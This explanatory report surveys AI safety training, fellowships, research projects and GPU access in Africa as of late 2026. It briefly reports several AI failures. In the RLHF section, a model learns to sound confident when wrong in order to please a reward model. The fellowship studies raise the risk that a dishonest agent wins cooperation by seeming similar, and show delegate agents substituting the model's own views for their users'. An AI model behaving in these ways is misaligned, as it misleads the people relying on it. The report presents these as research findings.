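Suppose a one-week workshop trains 25 lecturers, 80% of them teach the course to 100 students each, and half of those students finish. The workshop then produces 1,000 graduates in the first year, and more each year the lecturers repeat the course. If only half the lecturers teach it and a quarter of the students finish, the losses compound and the number falls to about 310.

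FATE's director hopes to train more than 30,000 students, allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reported from the launch in Lagos. That would average about 1,000 at each of the 30 universities. The $4 million would then come to about $133 per student, roughly a twentieth of what Condor Camp spent per person. But the 30,000 is a target, while Condor Camp had 24 actual participants.

AIMS held the pilot near Cape Town in June 2026, then two workshops in Lagos and one in Accra in August. The programme launched in South Africa in November with lecturers from five universities, according to *Google-Backed AI Research Programme Reaches South African Universities* (Whitehead, 2026). Few students can have finished a semester's course by now, so the published results come from workshop participants. AIMS South Africa's *In their own words* collects 36 of their comments, all favourable and selected for publication.

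Some of the lecturers' comments show how much they had to learn. Before the workshop, a participant in Ghana had thought that AI was just about prompts. One in Lagos came from neuroscience and medical education and had little coding experience. Teaching such people to train a model would be an achievement. But a lecturer who first learned about fine-tuning in August may struggle when a student's training run fails in October, so the continued support the programme has promised will matter more than the week-long workshop.

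#### Models and hardware

The curriculum includes more than 40 notebooks, which are web pages that mix explanations with code a student can edit and run. In the first course, students train a small language model from scratch. Google DeepMind's *05 Fine-Tune Your Model* starts with full fine-tuning of a small model, then moves to low-rank adaptation of larger ones such as Google's Gemma. The seventh course covers quantisation and how to estimate the memory a model needs.

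Students don't need to own a GPU for any of this. The practical exercises run on Google's cloud through a web browser, and students get free monthly credits, according to triAI's *Google DeepMind*. The notebooks are also on GitHub under open licences, so a lecturer can translate them or run them elsewhere. Google's separate tutorial, *Fine-tune Gemma in Keras using LoRA*, runs on a T4 GPU, so a free notebook is enough. Students still need a laptop and an internet connection that lasts through the exercise.

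With Gemma's open weights, students start from a model that already writes well, change how it behaves, and examine the result. Without open weights, they could train a small model from scratch, but it would be too weak to hold a useful conversation. A closed model's API would only let them practise prompting.

#### How much of it is safety?

One course of the eight, *Align Your Model*, deals directly with making models helpful and harmless. It takes five hours, about 13% of the time before the final project. Students learn reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that taught many chatbots to refuse harmful requests. They carry out its main steps in code:

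1. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices.
3. Further training adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

In the usual version of the second step, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

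P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match people's actual choices. The weakness is that the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer confident ones, the language model may learn to sound confident when it is wrong. A student who has built a reward model can test for this directly by having it score a hesitant correct answer and a confident false one.

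The other courses include plenty of ethics. Students consider consent and ownership when they collect data, work out who a project will affect, and look at how much energy and water AI uses. One Lagos participant was especially pleased that every technical concept came with a principle of responsible innovation. But the listed learning aims don't include red-teaming or tests for dangerous abilities. The closest topic to interpretability is a visualisation of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate words to one another.

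The supporting material also includes little on safety. AIMS South Africa's *Courses* (2026) lists three datasets for the alignment course, the fewest for any of the eight courses, compared with 18 for the final project. AIMS South Africa's *AI Research Foundations* suggests safety and alignment as one of several topics for guest lectures. AIMS also runs a free online community with more than 600 learners.

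A graduate of these courses would still have most of the technical skills needed to train an open model to refuse harmful requests in Zulu. They would know how to prepare the data, train the model on a small GPU and notice when it was memorising its examples. They would have had less practice in deciding which requests to test, or in telling whether the model had refused a request or failed to understand it.

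Lecturers could add some of that practice without changing the curriculum, because text classification is one of the three options for the final project. A student in Kano could collect chatbot replies in Hausa, label them as refusals, harmful answers or misunderstandings, and train a small open model to classify them. The project would need two fluent speakers to check the labels and a supervisor who knows why the misunderstandings category matters.

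## What do fellowships and research centres add?

Someone who has finished a course such as AI Research Foundations can fine-tune a small model, but has probably never spent months on a question that nobody has answered. Fellowships give people that experience. They often last three or four months and provide a stipend, a mentor from the field and a project that should end in a paper. Some also employ research managers, who help fellows plan the work and make progress when the mentor is busy. Universities can offer much the same for longer, through degrees and jobs.

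Jaco Du Toit in Cape Town went from a first course to a workshop paper in about fifteen months. Du Toit started an online alignment course in September 2024, attended Condor Camp that November, and helped build tests of AI agents for the UK AI Security Institute from January to March 2025. Du Toit then joined Sam Brown and Leo Hyams, who runs AI Safety South Africa, in a study of early signs of dangerous abilities. They presented it later that year at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Du Toit works as a machine learning engineer, so a student still learning to program would need longer. Each step also depended on an opportunity that someone else had organised, which a free model would not have supplied.

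### The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship

Ten fellows took part in the first Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town from January to April 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work with one another and with people, and of what goes wrong when they don't. AI Safety South Africa ran the programme, and the Cooperative AI Foundation provided money and oversaw the research. About one applicant in a hundred got in, according to the Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The mentors included Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University, Michiel Bakker of MIT and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind.

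#### Do similar models cooperate?

Akash Kundu studied whether AI agents cooperate more when they know that they think alike. Kundu tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A player has less reason to defect if they expect the other to make the same choice.

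Suppose that mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a player who defects alone gets 5. A player who is thinking of switching from cooperation to defection expects the other to switch too with probability b. The expected score from switching is:

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b

Continuing to cooperate earns 3, so switching gains nothing if b is at least 0.5. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) generalised this reasoning and compared it with what models do. They told each of nine models how similar it was to its opponent, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and recorded ten decisions at each level.

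Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80%. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own score and rarely included concern for the other player.

Four of the nine models were open, and all four were among the six that fit the pattern. The three exceptions were closed, so a study limited to open models would have missed them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, and its older GPT-4o chose largely at random. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then went back to defecting as the similarity rose further.

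None of this required access to weights, and the first experiment was cheap. It tested nine models on 13 versions of the prompt (the 11 levels and two controls), with ten repeats of each, for a total of 1,170 decisions. At 2,000 output tokens per decision, that is 2.3 million tokens, which would cost under $100 even at the late-2026 prices of the strongest closed models. The full study cost more because it covered five games and ten benchmarks.

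Some of the later results raise concerns about using similarity as a basis for trust. Gemini and Claude responded even to random similarity scores. When models judged similarity by reading each other's reasoning, they consistently rated it as high. A dishonest agent might therefore win another's cooperation just by seeming similar.

#### Agents that debate for absent users

Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt, a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of people who are not there. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can later join a debate on its own, write an opinion from those notes and rank the statements the group might adopt. The user can correct any of this afterwards.

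*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. The researchers measured how alike the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents working from notes opened with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The researchers suspect that the model's own view of a topic was replacing the user's.

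The comparison rests on only 33 opinions from interviews, against 766 from notes, and people who complete an interview may already hold more unusual views. The finding about models is a little firmer. Users could connect agents that ran elsewhere, on any model they chose, and the opinions from those agents were just as alike (0.747). If the similarity were peculiar to one model, opinions from this more varied group should have been less alike. The platform exchanges only text with its agents, so both open and closed models work.

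Omer Abead, another fellow, built a benchmark that tests whether agents can tell when it is appropriate to share private information. This benchmark also requires only text. Yves Bicker used reinforcement learning to study helpful dispositions, according to Stellenbosch University's Policy Innovation Lab. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so Bicker needed either an open model or a small agent trained from scratch.

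Habermolt came out in May and Kundu's paper in August, so at least three of the ten fellows had a public paper within about four months of the programme's end. Mentors co-authored both papers. The fellows clearly did real research, though people selected at odds of a hundred to one might have published something without the programme.

### What a fellow costs

The organisers planned to spend about $20,500 per fellow, and their funding request on Manifund gives the split:

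| Item | Share | Per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | 46% | $9,430 |
| Travel, meals and retreat | 12% | $2,460 |
| Accommodation | 10% | $2,050 |
| Research managers | 9% | $1,845 |
| Fee to the organisation that handles the grants | 8% | $1,640 |
| Office, overheads and memorabilia | 7% | $1,435 |
| Reserve | 6% | $1,230 |
| Compute | 2% | $410 |

At late-2026 prices, $410 would cover about 300 hours of A100 rental, or one run of the 15,000-answer safety test on a leading closed model. The planned $410 understates what the fellows used, because the cloud company Lambda donated GPU time. Even if that gift was worth ten times the planned amount, or $4,100 per fellow, the stipend would still have cost more than twice as much.

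Open models can therefore do little to make a fellowship cheaper. Free models and free hardware would have saved the organisers 2% of their budget. Most of the money pays for a person to stop other work for three months. The largest omission from the table is probably the mentors' time, which has no line in the budget.

Each fellow cost about eight times as much as a Condor Camp participant, but the fellowship lasted roughly thirteen times as long. It therefore cost less per person each week, at about $1,600 compared with $2,540 for Condor Camp.

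### African researchers, or research in Africa?

The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement doesn't give the number from each country, but each had at least one, so South Africa had at most three. A listing for the programme, *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, promised that at least 30% of fellows would be South African. If the organisers kept that promise, three fellows were South African and one came from each of the other countries, including Sudan, so four of the ten were African. If they didn't, between two and four were African.

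The organisers said they chose Cape Town for an international fellowship to open a route into the field for Africans and to meet a growing demand for safety researchers at South African universities. They also wanted a cheaper base than Britain or the United States, and an option for people who struggle to get visas for those countries. The listing offered no visa sponsorship, but fellows could come on visitor visas and get help with extensions.

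The visa argument also applies to some Africans, since a Sudanese researcher may find it very hard to get to London or San Francisco. The cost argument is weaker than it sounds, because accommodation, meals and office space came to only 16% of the budget, or $3,280 per fellow. If they cost three times as much in London, the total would rise by about a third, and the stipend might have to rise as well. The organisers published no budget for a comparable programme elsewhere, so the saving is unknown.

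Worldwide selection also favours people who have already had a good education. More than 1,000 people applied, and the organisers said that some African applicants had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) invited people at any career stage and said that potential mattered more than position. Even so, a student in Kano who has just finished a first course would have had little chance against those applicants.

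The experience that stays in Cape Town after the visitors leave may matter more than the make-up of the group. Claude Formanek was the fellowship's research manager and became a co-author of Habermolt. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes Formanek as a doctoral student at the University of Cape Town who aimed to develop AI talent in South Africa. A research manager who has guided ten projects can guide the next ten better, even after the foreign fellows have gone home. Duys studied applied mathematics at the same university, while Low works for a research group called Metagov, according to ShockLab's *Delegating Deliberation to Agents*. Local researchers also met the fellows at a workshop in Stellenbosch in March, and more than 80 guests attended the closing presentations.

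The fellowship built some African expertise, but most of its places went to people from outside Africa. In two years, the organisers could show how much it built by publishing where all ten fellows work and how many of them supervise anyone in Africa.

### ILINA

The ILINA Program in Nairobi, by contrast, recruits only Africans. Cecil Abungu, a doctoral student at Cambridge with law degrees from Nairobi and Harvard, coordinates it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Cecil Abungu*. Its fellows attend weekly seminars for about three months, then spend several more months on a project with a mentor. They can do the fellowship part-time and mostly from home.

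The ILINA Program (2024) announced a stipend of $3,500 for that year, when the project phase ran from September to November at 20 hours a week or more. By 2026 the stipend had risen to $5,000, according to the listing *Junior Research Fellowship*, but the project phase started in August. At the minimum hours, both stipends come to just under $15 an hour for the project, leaving nothing for the seminars. The Cape Town fellows got about $17 an hour for full-time work, plus housing and meals. ILINA has asked donors on Manifund for enough to pay each fellow $12,000, in line with similar programmes abroad.

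#### From law towards experiments

ILINA began with a broad range of subjects and later concentrated on governance. In 2024 it invited work on AI governance, technical alignment, animal welfare and pandemics. A year later, the ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* listed only governance questions, such as how existing legal standards could help prevent catastrophes. That year's seminar spent nine weeks on governance, starting with the basics of computers and deep learning, and three on research methods. Abungu told participants in *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* that the examples came mostly from the United States and the European Union. This is understandable because most of the law on frontier AI comes from there, but it leaves the fellows to work out what applies in Kenya.

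Open models make no difference to this kind of work, because it doesn't require a model. A lawyer who studies whether a court would protect a whistleblower at an AI company, for example, needs cases and statutes.

The ILINA Program's 2026 fellowship moved closer to experiments. It had a separate technical track for people who could program in Python. In one of the governance track's seven areas, fellows would also design and run tests of how people might misuse AI, for instance for surveillance, manipulation or biological harm, according to *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*. ILINA wanted social scientists with a basic grasp of statistics for this work.

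Mark Gitau's work shows how a law student can move from governance to evaluation. *Legally Mandated Pre-Deployment Evaluations* (Gitau, 2025), his law dissertation at Strathmore University in Nairobi, examined legal requirements to test AI before doctors in Africa use it. Abungu supervised the dissertation. A Mark Gitau, presumably the same person, also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, which is ILINA's most substantial publication on testing, though it reports no experiments.

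ILINA's former fellows have gone on to the GovAI fellowship in Britain, the AI Futures Fellowship and a training programme on animal advocacy, though ILINA doesn't say how many. These moves suggest that its training meets international standards, but the next step after ILINA has often been another fellowship rather than a job.

### Building tests for the British government

AI Safety South Africa has done more of the hands-on work. In late 2024 the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, offered to pay outsiders for new tests of the risks from AI systems that act on their own. It also wanted scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Hyams led a team of four that completed four of these commissions. Du Toit and Noah de Nicola described the work to local members at AI Safety South Africa's *Community Update*.

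A team can write and debug such a test on an open model, but the institute wanted tests for the most advanced systems, most of which are closed. The developers of those systems give the British government more access than they would give a group in Cape Town, so the team that builds a test may not get to run it on the models it was meant for.

Kenya had a similar experience in a joint test of AI agents by the international network of government institutes. Kenyan staff wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated the dataset into Swahili and checked results. Singapore ran the tasks on its own platform, supplied the instructions for checking and led the analysis of that part of the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) rates Kenya's independence as minimal and calls the arrangement "extractive collaboration". The paper found no record that Kenya ran any models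 or used its own computing power.

That label seems a little harsh, since Kenyan staff brought in risks from their own region and co-authored the results. They could also read answers that the others could not, which mattered because the automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Kenya could now run its ten tasks on an open model without asking anyone, and its staff would learn to manage a whole evaluation. To test a closed model, they would still need the developer's permission and have to pay its prices.

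#### Cheap tests that predict expensive ones

The Cape Town researchers then chose their own question. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues looked for short tests that predict how AI agents perform on long tasks, because long tests are expensive to build and run. They reasoned that an agent needs persistence, dexterity and adaptability before it can handle long tasks. They wrote programs that generate simple puzzles for each ability, then compared agents' scores on the puzzles with their results on SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix faults in real software.

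One adaptability puzzle, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench. Squaring that gives 0.90, so the puzzle accounted for about 90% of the variation in agents' SWE-bench scores. Three other puzzles had correlations above 0.8. Another short test took about ten steps, while the tests it tracked took hundreds. If every step costs about the same, the short test costs at least 90% less to run.

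The correlations don't show that adaptability makes an agent good at software. Stronger models do better at almost everything, so two tests with little in common can still rank a mixed group of models in the same order. The best of several puzzles will also look better than it is, because chance helped it come first. Brown and colleagues call the results preliminary and say their predictions have large error bars.

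Testing more models would narrow those error bars, and open models suit this work because they come in many sizes and generations. A forecast about the most dangerous systems would still have to be checked against the strongest closed models, but the short tests make that affordable for a small group. Britain's AI Security Institute has since supported AI Safety South Africa's research on evaluation methods through its *AISI Challenge Fund*.

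#### Projects that needed the weights

Interpretability was a small part of this work, and the part that open models made possible. One example is Brendon Chikavanga's talk at AI Safety South Africa on steering a model. Gray Manicom of Stellenbosch University is studying how interpretability could help adapt AI models to African settings. For instance, a researcher might look for the pattern that makes a model assume a patient is American, and change it.

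Manicom presented this at the March workshop. Two colleagues, Willem Fourie and Isabel Ray, proposed at the same workshop splitting a reward model's single score into separate moral components, so that an auditor can see which values a developer has taught the model. In practice, anyone trying this needs an open reward model, because they have to be able to train it and take it apart.

### The hub at the University of Cape Town

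A university can keep people for years, much longer than the few months a fellowship lasts. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025 (TechAfrica News, *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety*, 2025). Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry fund the hub, and its plans cover three years.

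The hub plans two courses at honours level, which in South Africa is a year of study after a bachelor's degree. One is an interdisciplinary course on African AI safety, peace and security, and the other is a technical course in the mathematics department. The UCT AI Initiative, which leads the hub, lists places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. It also plans red-teaming workshops and a quarterly hackathon, and offers researchers some computing resources.

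These numbers are small, but degrees take a long time. If an honours degree takes one year, a master's two and a doctorate three, the 20 students would study for a combined 26 years, compared with two and a half for the ten Cape Town fellows. University students also have supervisors who will still be there next year, though a doctorate that began in 2027 would outlast the hub's current three-year plan.

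The hub aims to produce at least six publications, train at least 20 researchers from seven countries, and tangibly influence policy in two African countries, according to the UCT AI Initiative. These targets are modest, and the publications are the easiest to check. Jonathan Shock, who leads the hub with Rachel Adams, contributed to the Ireri paper with support from the same two governments, so that paper may count as one of the six.

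Much of the hub's early research had little to do with models. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), its staff held discussions with community organisations about how AI harms women and girls, to build a register of those harms and find gaps in current policy. Researchers learn about such harms, which include abusive fake images, by listening to the people affected. The register could also give the hub's technical students something new to test, if the researchers and students work together.

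The annual report covers only the hub's first five months, so no honours student had time to finish. The first graduates will be a better measure, especially if the hub hires some of them. The Cape Town fellowship's listing included possible posts at the hub, so a fellow could also move from a three-month project into a longer research job in the same city.

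## Why does lack of compute still stop people who have free models?

A student can download an open model for free but still needs a machine to run it on. Renting a GPU for a small safety experiment costs a few dollars. Getting a cloud company to accept the payment, or keeping a long run going on a bad connection, may be harder than finding the money. For larger projects, such as training a language model, the price is the obstacle. Companies, universities and donors have announced many schemes to supply African researchers with GPUs, but by December 2026 few were open to someone who wanted to start work that week.

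### How many people have a GPU?

The most quoted figures come from *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), a guest post for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). It drew on usage data for 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, the contest platform. Only 1% had GPUs on site. Another 4% paid for cloud GPUs, typically with credits or investors' money. Most of that 4% could afford only about $1,000 a month. The other 95% worked on laptops without a GPU or used Google's free Colab notebooks.

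Tsado and Lee don't date the data, which must be at least two years old by now. The data also cover what Zindi members used, which may differ from what they needed. About three-quarters of the people who signed up for the two Zindi contests described earlier never took part, so some of the 95% may have had no project that needed a GPU. Both had a stake in the result, since Lee co-founded Zindi and Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which wants donors to install GPUs in Africa. Even so, the 95% figure would have to be far off for most members to have had good access.

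The finding has also been repeated inaccurately. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the obstacles to AI in Africa, says that the 95% rely on Colab. The original figure also includes people who had only a laptop, and nobody has published how many people were in each group. The difference matters because a free Colab notebook can fine-tune a model with 8 billion weights, but an ordinary laptop can't.

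Renting is now much cheaper than the UNDP post suggests. Tsado and Lee say that $1,000 a month buys about two hours a day on an A100, or roughly $16 an hour. Another of their examples, $5,000 a month for five hours a day, comes to $33 an hour. At the time, Amazon charged about $33 an hour for a machine with eight A100s, so in that example they may have mistaken the price of a whole machine for that of one GPU.

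In late 2026 a single A100 rents for as little as $1.35 an hour, or $2.21 from the larger company CoreWeave, according to pricegpu's *CoreWeave GPU Cloud Pricing*. At the lower price, running one nonstop costs about $1,000 a month, and running it two hours a day costs about $82 a month. People who already have $1,000 a month are therefore much better off than they were. For the 95%, the first step up costs tens of dollars a month, which is still a lot for a student with no income.

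The same correction applies to Tsado and Lee's claim that a company in a G7 country can revise its model every 30 minutes during training, while an African one may wait up to six days. They don't show the calculation, but six days at two hours a day is 12 GPU-hours, which would take 24 GPUs 30 minutes. At $1.35 an hour, the African company could now buy those 12 hours for about $16 and finish in half a day on one GPU, though a company with 24 GPUs would still be 24 times faster.

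### Paying for a GPU and reaching it

Cloud companies usually require an internationally accepted bank card. In 2021 only 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card, according to World Bank data cited by Manouan and colleagues. Mobile money is far more common, but they found that hardly any cloud companies accept it, apart from a few local ones such as ST Digital. Some sites take debit and prepaid cards, so more than 4.2% of people can pay, though banks may still block or cap spending in dollars. A student with $22 in a mobile wallet can afford 100 hours on a small GPU but may have no way to pay for them.

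Prices in dollars cause a second problem when the local currency falls, as the Nigerian naira and the Ghanaian cedi have done repeatedly. If a currency loses a share d of its value against the dollar, the local price of a GPU-hour goes up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − d)

A 50% fall in the naira against the dollar doubles the naira price of GPU time, and a 70% fall multiplies it by 3.3. This matters little to someone who needs $22 of computing next week, but it is a serious risk for a two-year project with a grant in naira, because GPU time in the second year may cost several times the budgeted amount. Holding the grant in dollars or buying the GPU time early would avoid the risk, where the funder and the bank permit it.

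Manouan and colleagues also list latency, the time a signal takes to reach a server and come back. From Africa, the median round trip to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud takes 74 to 84 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. This delay can make a voice assistant frustrating to use, but it hardly affects research. In the 15,000-answer safety test, a delay of 0.08 seconds adds 20 minutes if the student sends the questions one at a time, and about a minute if she sends twenty at once. On a rented GPU, the questions and the model are on the same machine, so the student notices the delay only while typing.

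Slow or unreliable connections are a bigger problem, especially for people who run models at home. Over a 10-megabit connection, a 16 GB model with 8 billion weights takes more than three and a half hours to download, and a 4-bit copy takes almost an hour. A rented GPU downloads the weights over its data centre's connection, so the student has to download only the answers, about 50 MB of text for the whole test.

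Power cuts are another reason to rent a GPU rather than buy one. Fewer than half of Africans get electricity from a reliable grid connection, according to Afrobarometer research that Manouan and colleagues cite. A cut stops a desktop computer at once and a laptop within a few hours, while a GPU in a distant data centre keeps working. The 250-hour laptop version of the safety test would take two weeks instead of ten days if the machine were off for six hours a day. A laboratory that buys its own GPU also has to buy batteries, and a desktop that draws 500 watts needs 2 kilowatt-hours of storage to run through a four-hour cut.

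### Runs that stop halfway

Free notebooks have time limits. Manouan and colleagues put Colab's free allowance at a couple of hours a week. Google doesn't publish a fixed limit, and Kaggle has usually allowed about 30 hours a week, so some students get much more. Both services end a session when it reaches its time limit or the browser has been disconnected for too long, then wipe the machine's memory and temporary disk.

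Interruptions are worst for fine-tuning, because each step builds on the one before. The program adjusts the model's weights thousands of times, and the latest values exist only in the GPU's memory until it saves them. If a ten-hour run stops after nine hours, before the program saves any weights, the student has to start over. On a service that ends every session after four hours, such a run would never finish.

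Students can avoid starting over when a session ends by regularly saving a checkpoint, which is a copy of everything the program needs to continue. They have to save it somewhere that outlasts the session, such as Google Drive. Low-rank fine-tuning helps here as well, because its checkpoints are small enough for free storage. For a model with 8 billion weights, each checkpoint contains the 84 MB add-on, about 340 MB of training records, and a note of which examples the program has already used. Full fine-tuning of the same model would need about 80 GB per checkpoint, far more than free storage holds.

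A short calculation shows how much time checkpoints save. Suppose interruptions come at random, on average once every M hours, and a run needs T hours of work. If every interruption sends the student back to the start, the run takes on average:

M × (e^(T/M) − 1)

When interruptions come every five hours on average and each one forces a restart from the beginning, a ten-hour run takes about 32 hours on average. If the program saves a checkpoint every 15 minutes, an interruption erases at most the work done since the last checkpoint. The expected time falls to about 10.3 hours, plus 20 minutes for 40 saves of half a minute each.

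Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work that an interruption can destroy. A standard approximation for the best interval between saves is √(2 × time per save × average time between interruptions). If each save takes half a minute and interruptions come every five hours on average, the best interval is about 17 minutes.

Rented GPUs have no session limit, but a beginner can still lose a run. A program started from an ordinary remote terminal usually stops when the connection drops. Free tools such as tmux keep it running in the background so the student can reconnect later. The charges also continue until the machine is shut down. A student who loses their connection for 12 hours after a run has finished pays $2.64 for an idle RTX 3090, about $16 for an A100 and more than $670 for the eight B300s that the largest open models may need. A line of code that shuts the machine down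 at the end of the run prevents this.

Evaluations are easier to protect because each answer is independent of the others, and Inspect can resume a failed evaluation from its log. None of these precautions is difficult, but a beginner without a mentor may learn about them only after losing a night's work.

### The machines that universities already have

Some African universities and governments own GPUs. Manouan and colleagues built the Africa Compute Tracker, an online map of the continent's larger computers. It uses manufacturers' reports, academic papers and government records to show each country's highest computing capacity and best type of GPU. Manouan and colleagues cite a count of up to 35 supercomputers in 11 countries, but most of the continent's capacity is in ordinary processors used for work such as weather forecasting.

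The five listed systems with GPUs have about 150 GPUs in total, many of them old. Senegal has 48 V100s, South Africa 36 V100s, Morocco about 20 A100s and 12 H100s, Côte d'Ivoire 24 K80s, and Tunisia eight A100s.

Their speed comparison makes the gap look larger than it is. They compare the 3.15 petaFLOPS (quadrillion calculations a second) of Toubkal, the Moroccan supercomputer, with the 5 petaFLOPS of a single Nvidia server with eight A100s. But supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, which is much easier. At 64 bits, Toubkal was many times faster than the server even before its upgrade. AI mostly runs on 16-bit or smaller numbers, so the number and age of the GPUs are a better guide to the gap.

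Old GPUs are still useful for safety work. A V100 has 16 or 32 GB of memory, enough to run an 8-billion-weight model, though the 16 GB version needs the model to be quantised. But Manouan and colleagues point out that newer techniques for processing long texts run slowly or not at all on such chips. Current AI software no longer runs on the K80, and Nvidia has dropped support for the V100 from its newest toolkit.

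#### Why buying more GPUs may not be enough

In March and April 2026, the Science for Africa Foundation, a research funder in Nairobi, surveyed institutions about their computing. It received 118 submissions from 28 countries, and *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa* (Korir, Mwangi and colleagues) analyses the 67 that were complete and consistent enough to use. Average readiness was 40.1%, or 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 3.

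This doesn't mean that 40% of institutions have enough computing power. Institutions rated themselves on four-level questions, and the researchers averaged the answers, giving the most weight to ordinary processors and GPUs, then to software, then to data storage, connections and energy, and the least to governance and finance. An institution with neither a cluster nor a GPU could not rise above the lowest tier. The foundation recruited through its own mailing lists, professional networks and LinkedIn, so institutions with no interest in computing probably didn't answer.

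The differences between countries are even less certain. Some countries sent only one or two usable replies, so the researchers pulled each country's average towards the overall one:

adjusted score = (n × country's average + 5 × 40.1) / (n + 5)

Here n is the number of replies. A country with two replies averaging 70% gets an adjusted score of 48.6%. The adjustment is a sensible precaution, but 67 replies from up to 28 countries is only two or three per country. The adjusted scores run from about 35% to 50%, and the real differences between countries are probably larger.

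Korir and colleagues conclude that scarce hardware is one of several constraints. GPUs and ordinary processors were among the weakest areas, but so were software and network connections. About 38 national research networks link African universities, but internal wiring, firewalls or the way a university shares out bandwidth can keep a fast campus connection from reaching the laboratory. Many institutions also lacked staff who could manage a group of GPUs and keep the software working. Data storage was first among the institutions' planned upgrades.

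A university's attempt to buy computing equipment can fail before the equipment is ever used. The university has to write a tender, satisfy the supplier's conditions and get the machine through customs, and in that time the quotation may lapse, the specification may go out of date or the grant may expire. The delay is expensive even when the machine arrives. Thwani (2026) reports in *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure* that Rob Simmonds, who works on a research cloud in Cape Town, said a cluster loses most value in its first 18 months. Simmonds therefore prioritizes getting a reliable system running quickly over maximum performance.

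The survey relies on institutions' own reports, and only nine people joined the follow-up discussion, so it can't show which constraint matters most. But it gives donors a reason to ask who will run a machine before they pay for it. Korir and colleagues recommend small local machines for learning and larger shared ones for heavy work, with remote help for sites that lack staff. That would suit safety research well, since a student can test an idea on one small GPU and use a bigger one only for the final run.

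### What can researchers use now?

In early December 2026, a researcher looking for free or local computing had these options:

| Source of compute | Status | Capacity | Price | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colab and Kaggle | Running | One small GPU, limited hours | Free | Anyone with an account |
| South Africa's national centre | Running | 36 V100s | Free or subsidised | African universities and research institutions |
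| Cassava, Cape Town | Running, reportedly full | 2,000 GPUs | No public list price | Mostly businesses |
| African Compute Initiative | In design in June, due by March 2027 | 300 users by the end of year three | Not announced | Mainly university researchers |
| UNDP compute nodes | In preparation in December 2025 | Not announced | Not announced | Start-ups, universities and creators |
| AISCA grants | Waiting list | Target of 35,000 recipients | Free | Innovators and researchers, at first in four countries |

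#### Cassava's AI factories

Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, runs the largest of these and calls its GPU data centres "AI factories". An executive put the Cape Town site at 2,000 GPUs (Tredger, 2026, *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*), more than ten times as many as the five systems above combined.

That is also fewer GPUs than Masiyiwa had described. Brainstorm, a South African technology magazine, reported him as saying that Cassava had bought 12,000 GPUs for five countries, apparently including 3,000 for Cape Town. According to *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, Cassava now wants up to $1 billion, mostly for more chips, and the Cape Town site is already at full capacity. While the site is full, a student with a small job may have to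 wait behind companies with contracts.

Masiyiwa has said that most of the continent's universities already have access to this computing power, IT-Online reported. That may be true if access means that a university could become a customer, but GPUs were among the weakest areas in the Science for Africa survey. Cassava also signed a memorandum promising access to the 3,000 members of a South African AI association, including researchers (Cassava Technologies, 2025). The Rockefeller Foundation says it has arranged Cassava computing for several of its grantees. Access through these agreements depends on which organisation a person belongs to.

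viabandwidth, a directory of GPU suppliers, lists Cassava's H200s with a request for a quote instead of a public price. Hyperstack's *AI Cloud Pricing* lists an H100 at $2.40 an hour, so a student can work out the cost of an experiment before contacting anyone. Local hosting is worth paying more for when patient records must stay in the country, but it adds little for public test questions.

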